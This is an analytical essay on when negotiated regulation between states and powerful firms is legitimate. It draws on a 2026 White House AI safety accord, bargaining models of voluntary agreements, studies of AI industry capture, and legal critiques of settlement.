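# Negotiated regulation between states and powerful firms: when it is legitimate if bargaining power is unequal

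## What is negotiated regulation, and what would make it legitimate?

Negotiated regulation means rules for firms' conduct that a government and those firms settle by bargaining. Some of these rules are legally binding, while others rest only on a public promise. Governments have long negotiated rules in fields such as car safety and privacy, and they now do so for artificial intelligence (AI). A negotiated rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightly made. This is harder to judge when one side has much more bargaining power than the other, or when the rule affects people who have no part in the negotiations.

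A recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) should monitor them for dangerous capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duty and contains no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding."

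Legal scholars have not settled what counts as regulation, as Orbach observed in *What Is Regulation?*, so it is unclear whether the accord qualifies. A definition limited to commands backed by sanctions would exclude it, but would also overlook much of what such a text can do. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), pointed out that the four safeguards apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models," including companies that never signed, and described several ways the promise could gain legal force. A regulator could treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice, customers and government buyers could write the safeguards into their contracts, and courts could come to see them as what a reasonably careful developer does. Legislators could also draw on them, since they often draft from existing industry practice. These are the firm's warnings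 about what might happen. The bargaining did continue after the ceremony, and on December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord is therefore best treated as weak regulation, and people other than its six signatories have grounds to object to it. Alaska Native News's *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* quoted two critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to what the accord will achieve, attacking the idea of self-regulation (an industry writing and policing its own rules). Representative Yvette Clarke objected to how the parties made it, complaining of "another closed-door meeting." By contrast, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato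 Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step.

### The forms, from pledge to settlement

The forms of negotiated regulation differ mainly in what follows when a firm breaks its word. In rough order of legal force, from weakest to strongest, they are:

- A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm that carries no penalty of its own. In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated a set of these with leading AI companies, among them Google and OpenAI.
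- An informal rule, also called soft law, is guidance, a code or a standard that shapes conduct without being binding law. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards of this sort.
- A negotiated agreement is a text in which the government and the firms each undertake something. It may or may not be enforceable. The Trump administration's drug-pricing deals with pharmaceutical manufacturers are a recent example.
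- A code backed by statute sets out how a firm can meet duties that a law already imposes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works this way. In the account of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Week in AI Governance*, most leading developers committed to signing it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused altogether.
- Negotiated rulemaking brings affected groups together to draft a rule, which an agency then issues through its usual procedure and which binds everyone it covers. The US Department of Education writes many of its student-aid rules in this way.
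- An enforcement settlement ends a case against a firm in return for obligations that a court or agency can enforce. Facebook accepted obligations of this kind after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained its users' data.

Self-regulation belongs on this list only where a government has bargained for it, because an industry that writes its own code unprompted is not negotiating with anyone.

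### Is all regulation negotiated?

The list implies that negotiated regulation is a separate family of tools from ordinary law, which a government simply imposes. Sharon Yadin, a scholar of regulation at Yezreel Valley College in Israel, rejects this division. In The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, she argued that agreements between regulators and firms are the "very core principle" of regulation. On her account, firms and officials can reach understandings at any stage, whether before a rule exists, while the agency drafts it, or when the agency supervises firms or takes action against them.

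Yadin's first example is car safety. She wrote that the binding technical requirements for carmakers in the United States rest on prior agreements between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates the industry, and the carmakers' trade associations. These agreements cover most of the industry, including BMW, Ford and Volkswagen. Because civil and criminal sanctions back the requirements, the field looks like command and control, the style of regulation in which the state sets detailed requirements and punishes those who do not meet them.

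In the Facebook settlements, bargaining came at the other end of the process, after a violation. The Federal Trade Commission Act contained a general prohibition on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. In the settlements, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to review the privacy implications of every new product and service, run a comprehensive data security program, and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. In Yadin's view, this amounted to rewriting the law for the largest social media platform, with the negotiated terms replacing the statute as the rules that mattered.

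She concluded from these cases that if firms and regulators negotiate the content of every rule in practice, the distinction between "hard" law and "soft" tools loses most of its importance, and choosing one instrument over another is "not that consequential." She applied this to AI, arguing that the debate over whether to govern AI companies through disclosure rules, detailed prohibitions or self-regulation may matter less than its participants assume.

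Yadin's own qualifications leave some room for the choice between a pledge and a law to matter. She claims only that regulation is negotiable in certain segments and at certain times, not that every rule is always open to negotiation with every firm. This is much weaker than the claim that "all forms of regulation are ultimately negotiated," and only the stronger claim would support the conclusion that this choice matters little. She also accepts that the type of rule matters in some ways, for example because some people associate hard rules with a firm regulator.

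But the Federal Trade Commission had a case against Facebook to settle because a statute already prohibited deceptive practices. Without that statute, Meta probably would not have accepted a privacy review of everything it launches. The law left the details open to bargaining, but it created a background threat, which is the chance of a sanction if bargaining fails.

Agreements on foreign investment are a closer comparison, because they and the AI accord are both openly negotiated. Connor Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can set conditions on foreign investments that pose national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), he compared the accord with the agreements his team used to negotiate with companies. By law, those agreements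 must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the safeguards. Martin objects that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

A firm that refuses terms in the CFIUS process also risks having its transaction prohibited. The National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* reports that in 2025 the president prohibited two transactions and officials were monitoring 234 agreements. But the same figures partly support Yadin's point, because site visits fell from 79 to 40 in a year, and even an enforceable agreement depends on how much officials choose to enforce it.

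So bargaining may shape the content of both pledges and laws, but legal form still affects who can act on a breach and the consequences of refusing. Yadin's thesis implies that anyone who considers bargains between unequal parties illegitimate cannot avoid the problem by preferring legislation, because the legislation may itself record a bargain. In a conference paper also called *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, Yadin (2026) raised but did not settle the question of whether agreement-based regulation can succeed without basic trust among industry, regulators and the public.

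### Consent, procedure and results

Much of the vocabulary for judging legitimacy comes from research on the European Union, whose institutions make binding decisions at some distance from voters. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways of justifying authority. The usual reference is his *Governing in Europe* (1999), and he restated the distinction in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004), a paper on legitimacy beyond the nation-state. Input-oriented arguments appeal to the collective preferences of the governed, and output-oriented arguments appeal to their common interests. For instance, a government can defend a tax by saying that voters chose it or that it pays for something they need.

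Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought this left out what happens in between. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added "throughput," the quality of the governing process. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judged throughput by whether policy-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open.

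These become three grounds of legitimacy when adapted to bargains between governments and firms. The first is consent, which depends on whether the people whom a rule binds or affects agreed to it, in person or through representatives, and whether they could have refused. The second is procedure, which covers whether the parties made the rule in public, whether they gave reasons, and what chance others had to be heard. The third is results, meaning whether the rule serves the common interest once it is in force.

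Scharpf's scheme fits negotiated agreements imperfectly in one respect, because he had citizens in mind and the party that consents to these agreements is usually a company. Its consent can justify the burden on the company but not the effects on anyone else. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein made this argument about American health policy in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Governance by Consent in Health Policy?* (2026). She wrote that even when a firm freely agrees, its agreement does not explain why a private bargain should replace the statutory authority, public procedures and accountability that ordinarily legitimate government action.

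One of her cases shows that an agreement can meet some grounds for legitimacy and fail others. After negotiations with the Department of Health and Human Services, major American health insurers pledged to reform prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor obtain the insurer's approval before a treatment. If the insurers were free to refuse, and approvals do become faster, the pledge does well on consent and on results. It still fails on procedure, since patients and clinicians had no part in the negotiation. Conversely, an open process in which every affected group takes part and signs may still produce a standard too weak to prevent any harm.

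Negotiated regulation needs more justification when the stakes are higher. Scharpf argued that where vital interests are involved, only very powerful arguments will persuade people to comply with a decision they dislike. A closed negotiation over the wording of a product label may trouble nobody. The AI accord deals with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so by Scharpf's reasoning it needs much stronger justification than a label does.

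### Who is stronger than whom

"Unequal bargaining power" can refer to several situations, each open to different objections. Bargaining power, the ability to get favorable terms, depends largely on what each side can expect if the talks fail.

When a firm is stronger than the government, the danger is capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms' interests instead of the public's because the government cannot get better terms. Weak terms do not prove that this has happened, because a government that does not want strong rules may sign much the same document. The AI accord is a reason for caution. In *Incumbent Advantage*, the commentary site AI Central noted that the signatories had spent September calling for binding federal oversight, and that the accord demanded less than any of them had publicly requested. But Trump opposed new legislation, so the government may not have wanted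 stronger terms.

When the government is stronger than the firm, the firm may not have freely consented. Epstein's example is the hospitals that withdrew gender-affirming care after the federal government threatened their funding. She looked for a test in contract law, which does not require equal bargaining power and lets a party drive a hard bargain and keep most of the gains. But under the doctrine of economic duress, a party may be able to escape an agreement if a wrongful threat left it with no reasonable alternative. Epstein did not claim that the doctrine applies directly to deals with the government. She used it to distinguish pressure that any negotiator might exert from pressure that means an agreement can't meaningfully be called voluntary, such as exclusion from an essential program or aggressive enforcement unrelated to the violation in question.

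The remaining imbalance is between the negotiators as a group and the absent parties, the people whom an agreement affects but who have no seat in the negotiation. Patients are in this position when insurers bargain with a health department. For the AI accord, the absent parties include smaller developers and members of the public exposed to a model's failures. AI Central argued that the signatories had in effect written rules that they already satisfy, and that smaller competitors would bear the full cost of compliance if the accord ever became law. This is opinion, from a site that had already accused the large companies of capture, but the mechanism is plausible. It also does not require unequal negotiators, because a government and a firm of equal strength can strike a balanced deal at the expense of absent parties.

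### Two answers

One response to these problems is to reserve negotiation for parties of similar strength. On this view, a bargain between unequals mostly reflects which party was stronger, and calling it an agreement gives it authority it doesn't deserve. Public law exists partly to compensate for such differences in strength. An agency that makes rules in the ordinary way must stay within the powers a legislature gave it, and it may have to explain its decisions, hear affected groups and defend the result in court. These protections do not depend on how well anyone bargains. A government that gives them up to negotiate with a powerful firm loses its advantage over that firm, and groups absent from the negotiation lose their opportunity to be heard.

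The other response is to let unequal parties negotiate, but with safeguards. Its supporters can point out that parties of equal strength are rare, so a strict rule would forbid most of the agreements governments now make, including some that help the weaker side. Agreements can also be faster and more flexible than formal rules, and sometimes more durable. Epstein, who took this position, would require the government to disclose what each side promised and received, whether either could have walked away, and what would have happened if the firm had refused. Officials should also state their legal basis for acting and explain why they chose negotiation when other people would bear the consequences.

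The disagreement depends largely on what would happen if the parties did not negotiate. If a legislature is ready to pass a good statute, a weak agreement that displaces it is a loss, and the case for reserving negotiation for equals is strong. If the realistic alternative is no rule, refusing to negotiate protects nobody, and even a poor bargain may leave the weaker side better off. Announcing an agreement can also move a country from the first situation to the second, because the government then has less reason to legislate.

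## What gives a firm or a government bargaining power?

A party's bargaining power comes mainly from its fallback, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail, because it has no reason to accept worse terms. A firm that expects a strict law will concede a lot to avoid it, but one that expects the government to do nothing will concede little, however skilled the officials are. Size matters less than it seems to, since a very large company is in a weak position if a court is about to rule against it, and a small agency is in a strong one if legislators usually follow its advice.

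Economists began to model such negotiations in the 1990s, when governments were increasingly accepting agreements with polluters instead of passing laws. Their models concern pollution, but the reasoning applies to any effort that costs a firm money and benefits other people.

### Bargaining under a threat of law

Much of this work builds on Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator and a firm negotiate over how far the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law, with a probability neither can change. Their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement both prefer to waiting for the legislature. How much the firm cuts under that agreement depends on how likely the law is.

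Suppose, for example, that a firm can put an amount of effort, a, into making its product safe. The effort is worth 10a to the public and costs the firm a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The regulator wants to maximize the net benefit, 10a − a²/2, which peaks at 50 when a = 10. A law would therefore require a = 10, which would cost the firm 50. With no law and no agreement, the firm makes no effort.

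If the law is 50% likely, refusing to agree costs the firm 25 on average, so it will accept any a up to 7.07, where a²/2 reaches 25. The regulator can also expect a net benefit of 25 from refusing, so it will accept any a from 2.93, where 10a − a²/2 reaches 25. If the law is only 10% likely, both expected values drop from 25 to 5, and the range of possible agreements falls to 0.51–3.16.

| Chance of a law | Least the regulator will accept | Most the firm will accept |
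|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 3.16 |
| 50% | 2.93 | 7.07 |
| 90% | 6.84 | 9.49 |

The threat sets the range of possible outcomes, while patience, skill and the ability to make a final offer only determine where in that range the outcome falls. A regulator with a 10% threat gets 3.16 if it wins every point, barely more than the 2.93 it would get with a 50% threat if it lost every point.

The firm and the regulator have room to agree because a moderate effort that is certain costs less than a gamble between no effort and a large effort. At a = 5, for example, the firm pays 12.5 instead of an expected 25, and the net benefit is 37.5 instead of 25. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) adds that an agreement spares the regulator the cost of getting a law passed.

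But these gains may not reach everyone. The regulator in the example subtracts the firm's costs from the public's benefits, as a regulator concerned with society as a whole would. People who are exposed to the product's risks but own no part of the firm gain nothing from its savings. A 50% chance of the law is worth 50 to them, so they would want a pledge of at least a = 5. Any pledge between 2.93 and 5 leaves both negotiators better off and these people, who take no part in the negotiation, worse off, even if the negotiators have equal bargaining power.

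Segerson and Miceli found that the firm generally makes more effort when a law is more likely, and that a sufficiently likely law can make the socially best level of effort possible but doesn't guarantee it. The invented example is less favorable because effort costs the same under an agreement as under a law, so the firm would reach a = 10 only if the law were certain to pass. Segerson and Miceli, by contrast, were interested in agreements partly because their flexibility can make compliance cheaper.

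Regulators have a harder task when they negotiate with several firms, because an agreement that prevents legislation benefits every firm in the industry, including those that contribute nothing. Each firm would therefore like the others to make the effort. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that the firm with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental control essentially determines the outcome, which she called the "toughest firm principle." By this reasoning, a single text for six AI companies would tend toward what the most resistant company would sign. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI was less exposed to this problem because a company could sign one chapter, as xAI did, or stay out, as Meta did, without stopping the others from signing.

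### When a pledge weakens the threat

The regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model would turn down a very weak pledge, because it weighs the pledge against the chance of getting a law instead. In practice, a pledge can make a law less likely without anyone weighing the two. A company may announce the pledge on its own, or legislators may see a signing ceremony and move on to other problems.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that signing cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 10%. A pledge of a = 2 has a net benefit of 18. The public has a 90% chance of getting only this and a 10% chance that the law passes anyway, with a net benefit of 50. The expected net benefit is therefore 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 50 = 21.2. Without the pledge it would have been 25, so the pledge leaves the public worse off. A pledge of a = 3 has a net benefit of 25.5, which raises the expected total to 27.95 and leaves the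 public better off. The break-even pledge is about 2.55.

The firm's expected cost falls from 25 to 6.8 with the weaker pledge and to 9.05 with the stronger one, so it has a good reason to offer the weaker one first. The break-even point is higher, at about 4.44, for people who bear the risks and have no share in the firm's savings, so they would be worse off even with the pledge of a = 3.

Firms can head off a law by regulating themselves first. Economists call this preemption, and they disagree about how worrying it is. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled an industry whose customers dislike its pollution. The customers can press for a law, but they must first spend time and money informing themselves and organizing. Before they do, the firms can voluntarily cut pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

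In a working version of their paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) show that whether firms preempt regulation with voluntary cuts depends on how much it costs customers to organize. If those costs are very high, customers will never campaign, so firms don't need to act. If they are very low, buying customers off costs more than fighting them, so firms may abandon voluntary cuts and accept legislation. Firms preempt regulation when the costs fall in between. The paper concludes that a government that subsidizes consumer advocates may therefore make consumers worse off, by replacing cheap self-regulation with an expensive political fight.

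They also showed that when preemption occurs, both firms and customers can gain from it. A voluntary cut raises the total reduction a campaign would win, since any cut required by law would come on top of it. If customers still choose not to campaign, they must prefer the voluntary cut to the fight they would otherwise have had. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

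The pledge of a = 2 had a different result because, in the model, the people who suffer from the pollution decide whether a pledge is good enough. They know what they are giving up, and a pledge that is too weak does not stop them from pushing for a law. In the invented example, a pledge lowers the chance of a law whatever the affected people think. AI is probably closer to the invented example, because few members of the public can judge whether a company's safety testing is adequate, and organizing millions of people around a risk that most have not experienced is expensive.

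Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40% over this period, although no regulation limited these chemicals. A federal law had required companies to report their releases since 1987, which made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. The researchers used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that states where a larger share of residents belonged to these groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. Their statistical method allowed for the possibility that people who care about the environment choose to live in cleaner states.

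The finding fits the theory but does not prove it. Membership may also reflect other pressures on firms, such as customers who prefer clean products. The lack of figures from before 1987 also prevented a direct test of whether disclosure caused the fall. The study did not measure whether the voluntary cuts left people better off than a law would have.

Fleckinger and Glachant reached a gloomier result by giving the regulator some control over the threat of a law. In their model, the regulator can make a law more likely by working for it, for instance by gathering evidence, but this takes resources. The firm can make some effort before talks begin. In the invented example, an early effort of 2 cuts the most that a law could add from 50 to 32. The regulator then has less reason to work for the law, so the threat weakens and the firm negotiates better terms. An AI company that publishes its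 own safety policy before it meets officials could gain in the same way, whether or not it intends to.

Fleckinger and Glachant concluded that self-regulation reduces welfare if it leads to a negotiated agreement, but improves welfare if the regulator can only legislate. Self-regulation makes no difference in either case if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass. They could not say in general whether governments should give up negotiated agreements, because that depends on which side bargains better.

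### What the simple models leave out

In the invented example, both sides know the firm's costs, but actual firms know their costs better than regulators do and have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the firm persuades the regulator that its effort costs a², twice the true amount. The regulator then believes the best law would require only a = 5. If that law is 50% likely, the range of possible agreements falls from 2.93–7.07 to 1.46–3.54. The most the regulator can get is now close to the 3.16 it could get under a 10% threat, even though the chance of a law is still 50%.

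The example also leaves out what happens after the parties sign. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considered this for agreements that are not legally binding. The regulator can then punish a broken pledge only by seeking a law later, and a firm may not care much about later costs. Suppose, in the example with a 50% threat, that the firm counts a future cost at 60% of a present one. The threat then has an expected cost to the firm of 15 instead of 25, and the firm will keep a pledge only up to a = 5.48. It would sign a pledge of a = 6 and then break it, because even a broken pledge delays the law. In Glachant's full model, the regulator does not know how heavily the firm discounts future costs, so it can't be sure whether the firm is signing only to gain time.

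Glachant found that neither agreements nor laws are always better. Lobbying weakens the law a government could pass, which makes an agreement more attractive, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. In longer relationships, a firm that will need the regulator's goodwill later has a reason to keep its word, but a regulator that repeatedly threatens a law without delivering one loses credibility.

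The chance that a law will pass is rarely fixed. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models it as the result of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. Groups that cannot attend a negotiation therefore still have some influence on it. Their campaigning creates part of the threat on which the regulator relies, so a government that keeps them uninformed weakens its own position.

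The most important assumption for legitimacy is that the regulator wants what is best for society. Officials may also want a quick success, the industry's goodwill or the publicity of signing an agreement. If the regulator in the example values the agreement itself at 10, in addition to the agreement's benefit to the public, it will accept an effort of 1.63 under a 50% threat, instead of the 2.93 it would otherwise require.

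The modest terms of the White House accord are hard to interpret. They may reflect a low chance of legislation, in which case a more credible threat of legislation would improve the next agreement. But the government may not have wanted stronger terms, and then the threat would not help because the people negotiating for the public would not use it.

### The obsolescing bargain

Fallbacks also change over time. The best-known theory of how they change comes from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon's book on multinational companies and the countries in which they invest. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarized his argument in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the first bargain favors the company. Afterward, it cannot move a mine or a refinery, so the host government can impose new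 conditions. The original bargain is "obsolescing" because the balance of power that produced it no longer exists.

Vernon's theory fits one part of the AI industry well. A data center, the warehouse of computers on which companies train and run their models, is hard to move once built. Its owner has paid for the building, the cooling and the connection to the power grid, and would lose most of that money by leaving. A host government can therefore offer generous terms at the start and later demand more tax, stricter limits on water use or better security. The company can remove the chips, but they are only part of what it has spent. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so the company must regularly decide whether to buy new ones for the same site, and it regains some bargaining power each time.

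The theory fits models and staff much less well. A trained model is a set of files that a company can copy to another country in hours, and customers in one country can use a model that runs in another. Researchers are harder to move than files but easier than buildings. A country that hosts a data center therefore gains power over how the company runs it, but not much over how the company designs, trains and tests its models elsewhere. The company's home government is in a different position because the headquarters, the executives and many of the staff are in its jurisdiction.

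The bargain can also shift toward the firm. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) warn that government agencies become dependent on technology companies through partnerships to redesign public digital infrastructure. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one company's model has sunk costs of its own. Retraining staff and replacing software would be expensive, so the company can ask for better terms at the next renewal. Over time, the side that would lose less by ending the relationship gains power.

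Vernon's theory doesn't fully explain what happened even in the industries for which he devised it. Governments seized foreign companies' local businesses increasingly often until the mid-1970s, but seizures then became rare, even though the theory implied that host countries were growing stronger. One likely reason is that exploiting current investors scares off future ones, which matters a great deal to any country that hopes to attract more data centers.

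### The levers on each side in 2026

A lever gives a party bargaining power by improving its own fallback or worsening the other side's. AI companies have four main ones:

- **Expertise.** Companies know more than officials about what their models can do and what safeguards would cost. As the example of exaggerated costs showed, this affects what a regulator thinks is reasonable to ask for.
- **Choice of investment site.** A company can build its next data center or research office in a country with lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws in order to remain attractive to technology companies. The lever is strongest before the company has spent its money.
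- **Withdrawal of products.** A company can delay a product in a country or keep it out altogether. Birhane and colleagues cite research which found that technology companies withhold services in this way to put pressure on regulators. The company loses sales by doing so, so the threat is more believable in a small market than in a large one.
- **Lobbying.** This works mainly on the chance of a law. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

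Governments have levers of their own:

- **Market access.** A government can make safety obligations a condition of selling in its territory. This gives the European Union influence over companies that have their headquarters elsewhere, because they want its customers.
- **Procurement.** A government can also demand safeguards as a buyer, but it has less power to do so once its agencies depend on a particular supplier.
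- **Chip exports.** The most advanced models require specialized chips, and the United States restricts their export. It can use this lever on foreign developers and on American companies that want to build abroad. Most countries have nothing comparable.
- **Liability.** Courts can make a developer pay for harm that its model causes, and legislators can widen or narrow that responsibility. A company that fears large damages has a reason to accept clear safety duties, particularly if a government offers some legal protection in return.

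These levers give less bargaining power if using them hurts the party that holds them. A health department that cancels a contract may lose a service it needs, and a company that leaves a large market gives up revenue to competitors. A government may also misuse its levers, for example by threatening to cancel a contract over an unrelated dispute.

Bargaining power also depends on who controls each source of it. The officials who negotiate an agreement may have no authority over export licenses, and they do not control how courts rule on liability. A company, by contrast, can usually decide as a single organization whether to release a product or build a data center. A government therefore often has less power in a particular negotiation than a list of its powers would suggest. But this division of authority can also help the government, because a negotiator who cannot call off lawsuits or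 stop a legislature from acting cannot trade those threats away for a weak pledge.

### How companies influence what governments want

Most of these sources of bargaining power affect the terms a government can get, but expertise and lobbying can also affect the terms it wants, which is closer to regulatory capture. Two studies have examined how AI companies exert this kind of influence, one by asking experts and the other by reading news reports.

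Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people working on AI policy in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked them to add any that were missing and say which mattered most in AI.

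The most common answer, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all. Advocacy, meaning direct participation in policymaking, or what most people would call lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Influence over academic research came up in ten, and managing the information that reaches policymakers came up in nine. Influence through the media and policymakers' deference to high-status people in the industry came up in seven each.

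Most of the interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. They worried less that leading companies would seek strict rules to shut out smaller competitors, which was the concern in much of the public debate at the time. Most of them did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it had while the debate was still going on.

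That was a judgment about early 2024, before the accord and much other bargaining that now matters. The counts show which channels experts noticed after the researchers gave them a list, but don't measure how much any channel changed a policy. The prominence of agenda-setting still matters for negotiated regulation, because if companies have already influenced which options officials regard as realistic, officials may count a modest agreement as a success even though no one has made a threat or an offer.

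Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, and influence over public debate. They drew on earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and on news reports about AI regulation that seven experts discussed over more than ten months of weekly meetings. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 of which experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

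The team identified 249 instances. The most common categories were influencing public debate and evading existing law, such as privacy or copyright rules. Almost half of the articles contained an argument justifying the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed each disagreement and left out any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a legitimate way to settle the final labels, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached quite different totals.

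The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that experts had collected and in 3% of those from Reuters. This gap reflects how the articles were selected rather than how often lobbying occurred, because the experts had collected articles relevant to the subject, while ordinary news reports seldom describe what happens in private meetings. The study is thus a better guide to the range of tactics than to how common each one is. It states that it does not measure the extent of capture or its causes.

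The two studies also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues require a policy that goes against the public interest and that resulted from industry influence. Birhane and colleagues count mechanisms of capture whether or not any policy changed, so their 249 instances are not a count of captured decisions. The stricter definition is better suited to judging a particular agreement, but it requires some account of the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, 15 of the 17 interviews included preventing harm. There was little agreement beyond that, and the answers covered 14 different goals, including innovation, fairness, competitiveness and empowering communities.

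## Should negotiation be reserved for parties of similar strength?

The fullest arguments for limiting negotiation to parties of similar strength come from a debate about lawsuits. From the 1970s, American judges and legislators promoted alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means ways of ending a dispute without a court judgment. These include direct negotiation; mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties reach an agreement; and arbitration, in which a private person decides the case. Supporters expected ADR to be cheaper, quicker and less hostile than a trial. Critics thought the weaker party would often be worse off as a result.

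### Repeat players and one-shotters

The critics take much of their vocabulary from Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* later described as perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter sorts parties by how often they go to court. "One-shotters," such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse, go rarely and often have a lot at stake. "Repeat players," such as insurance companies and prosecutors, handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them.

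Galanter described how repeat players have an advantage even when the law treats everyone the same. They can write the contract that is later disputed. They have specialists on hand, know the court's staff, and can build a reputation for not backing down. They can also risk a heavy loss in one case to get better results on average over many, a risk that someone with a single claim usually can't take.

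Repeat players can also bargain to shape future rules. They can settle the cases they would probably lose and go to trial in those likely to set a helpful precedent, while a one-shotter normally just wants the money. Galanter took his example from research on disputes between car manufacturers and dealers whose franchises they had canceled. A manufacturer could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a favorable reading of the law to guide its later conduct. This produced a series of precedents that favored the manufacturers.

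Repeat players also learn from experience which rules matter in practice, so they can concede symbolic points and hold firm on practical ones. A publicly signed agreement may therefore contain concessions that change little.

Galanter wrote mainly about litigation, but he thought regulation worked in much the same way. He cited a study of parking rules near a pier, which came to suit the regular users, the shipping company and the longshoremen, more than the occasional visitors.

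### Fiss's case against settlement

Owen Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, made the best-known attack on ADR. Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued that its supporters had the wrong kind of dispute in mind. They pictured two neighbors of roughly equal means, for whom a settlement is simply a forecast of what a court would decide. He had in mind cases such as a worker suing a large corporation over an injury, and he described three ways in which unequal resources distort a settlement there:

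- The poorer party may be unable to collect and analyze the information needed to predict the result of a trial, and so can't tell a good offer from a bad one.
- The poorer party may need money at once, and so may accept much less than the claim is worth.
- The poorer party may be unable to pay for a trial, including the costs that the other side can impose by demanding documents and testimony.

Fiss added that settling does not spare the poorer party the cost of a trial, because the defendant can subtract that cost from the offer. Suppose a court would award an injured worker $100,000 and a trial would cost her $30,000. She gains from any offer above $70,000, and an employer who knows this need not offer much more. But settling would also save the employer its own legal costs. If those were also $30,000, the employer would gain from any settlement below $130,000, and an even split of the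 savings would give the worker the full $100,000. Fiss's point therefore depends on the employer being able to bear the costs of a trial more easily than the worker, which is often true of a company that can pass them on to customers.

Fiss admitted that wealth distorts court judgments as well as negotiated settlements, since better lawyers win more cases. But a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part. In a case about conditions in Texas prisons, the judge ordered the federal government to join the proceedings and investigate the prisoners' complaints, and eventually ordered sweeping changes. Fiss expected such measures to make only a small difference in most cases. He thought the difference in aims mattered more, because inequality of wealth counts as a legitimate part of bargaining, while a judge at least tries to counteract it.

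His remaining objections would apply even if the parties were equals. One is that nobody may have the authority to consent on behalf of a large group. Another is that many settlements need years of supervision by a judge who never heard the evidence. In 1960, for example, a judge deciding whether to relax a 1920 settlement with the meatpacking industry had to reconstruct what the danger had been at the time of the settlement.

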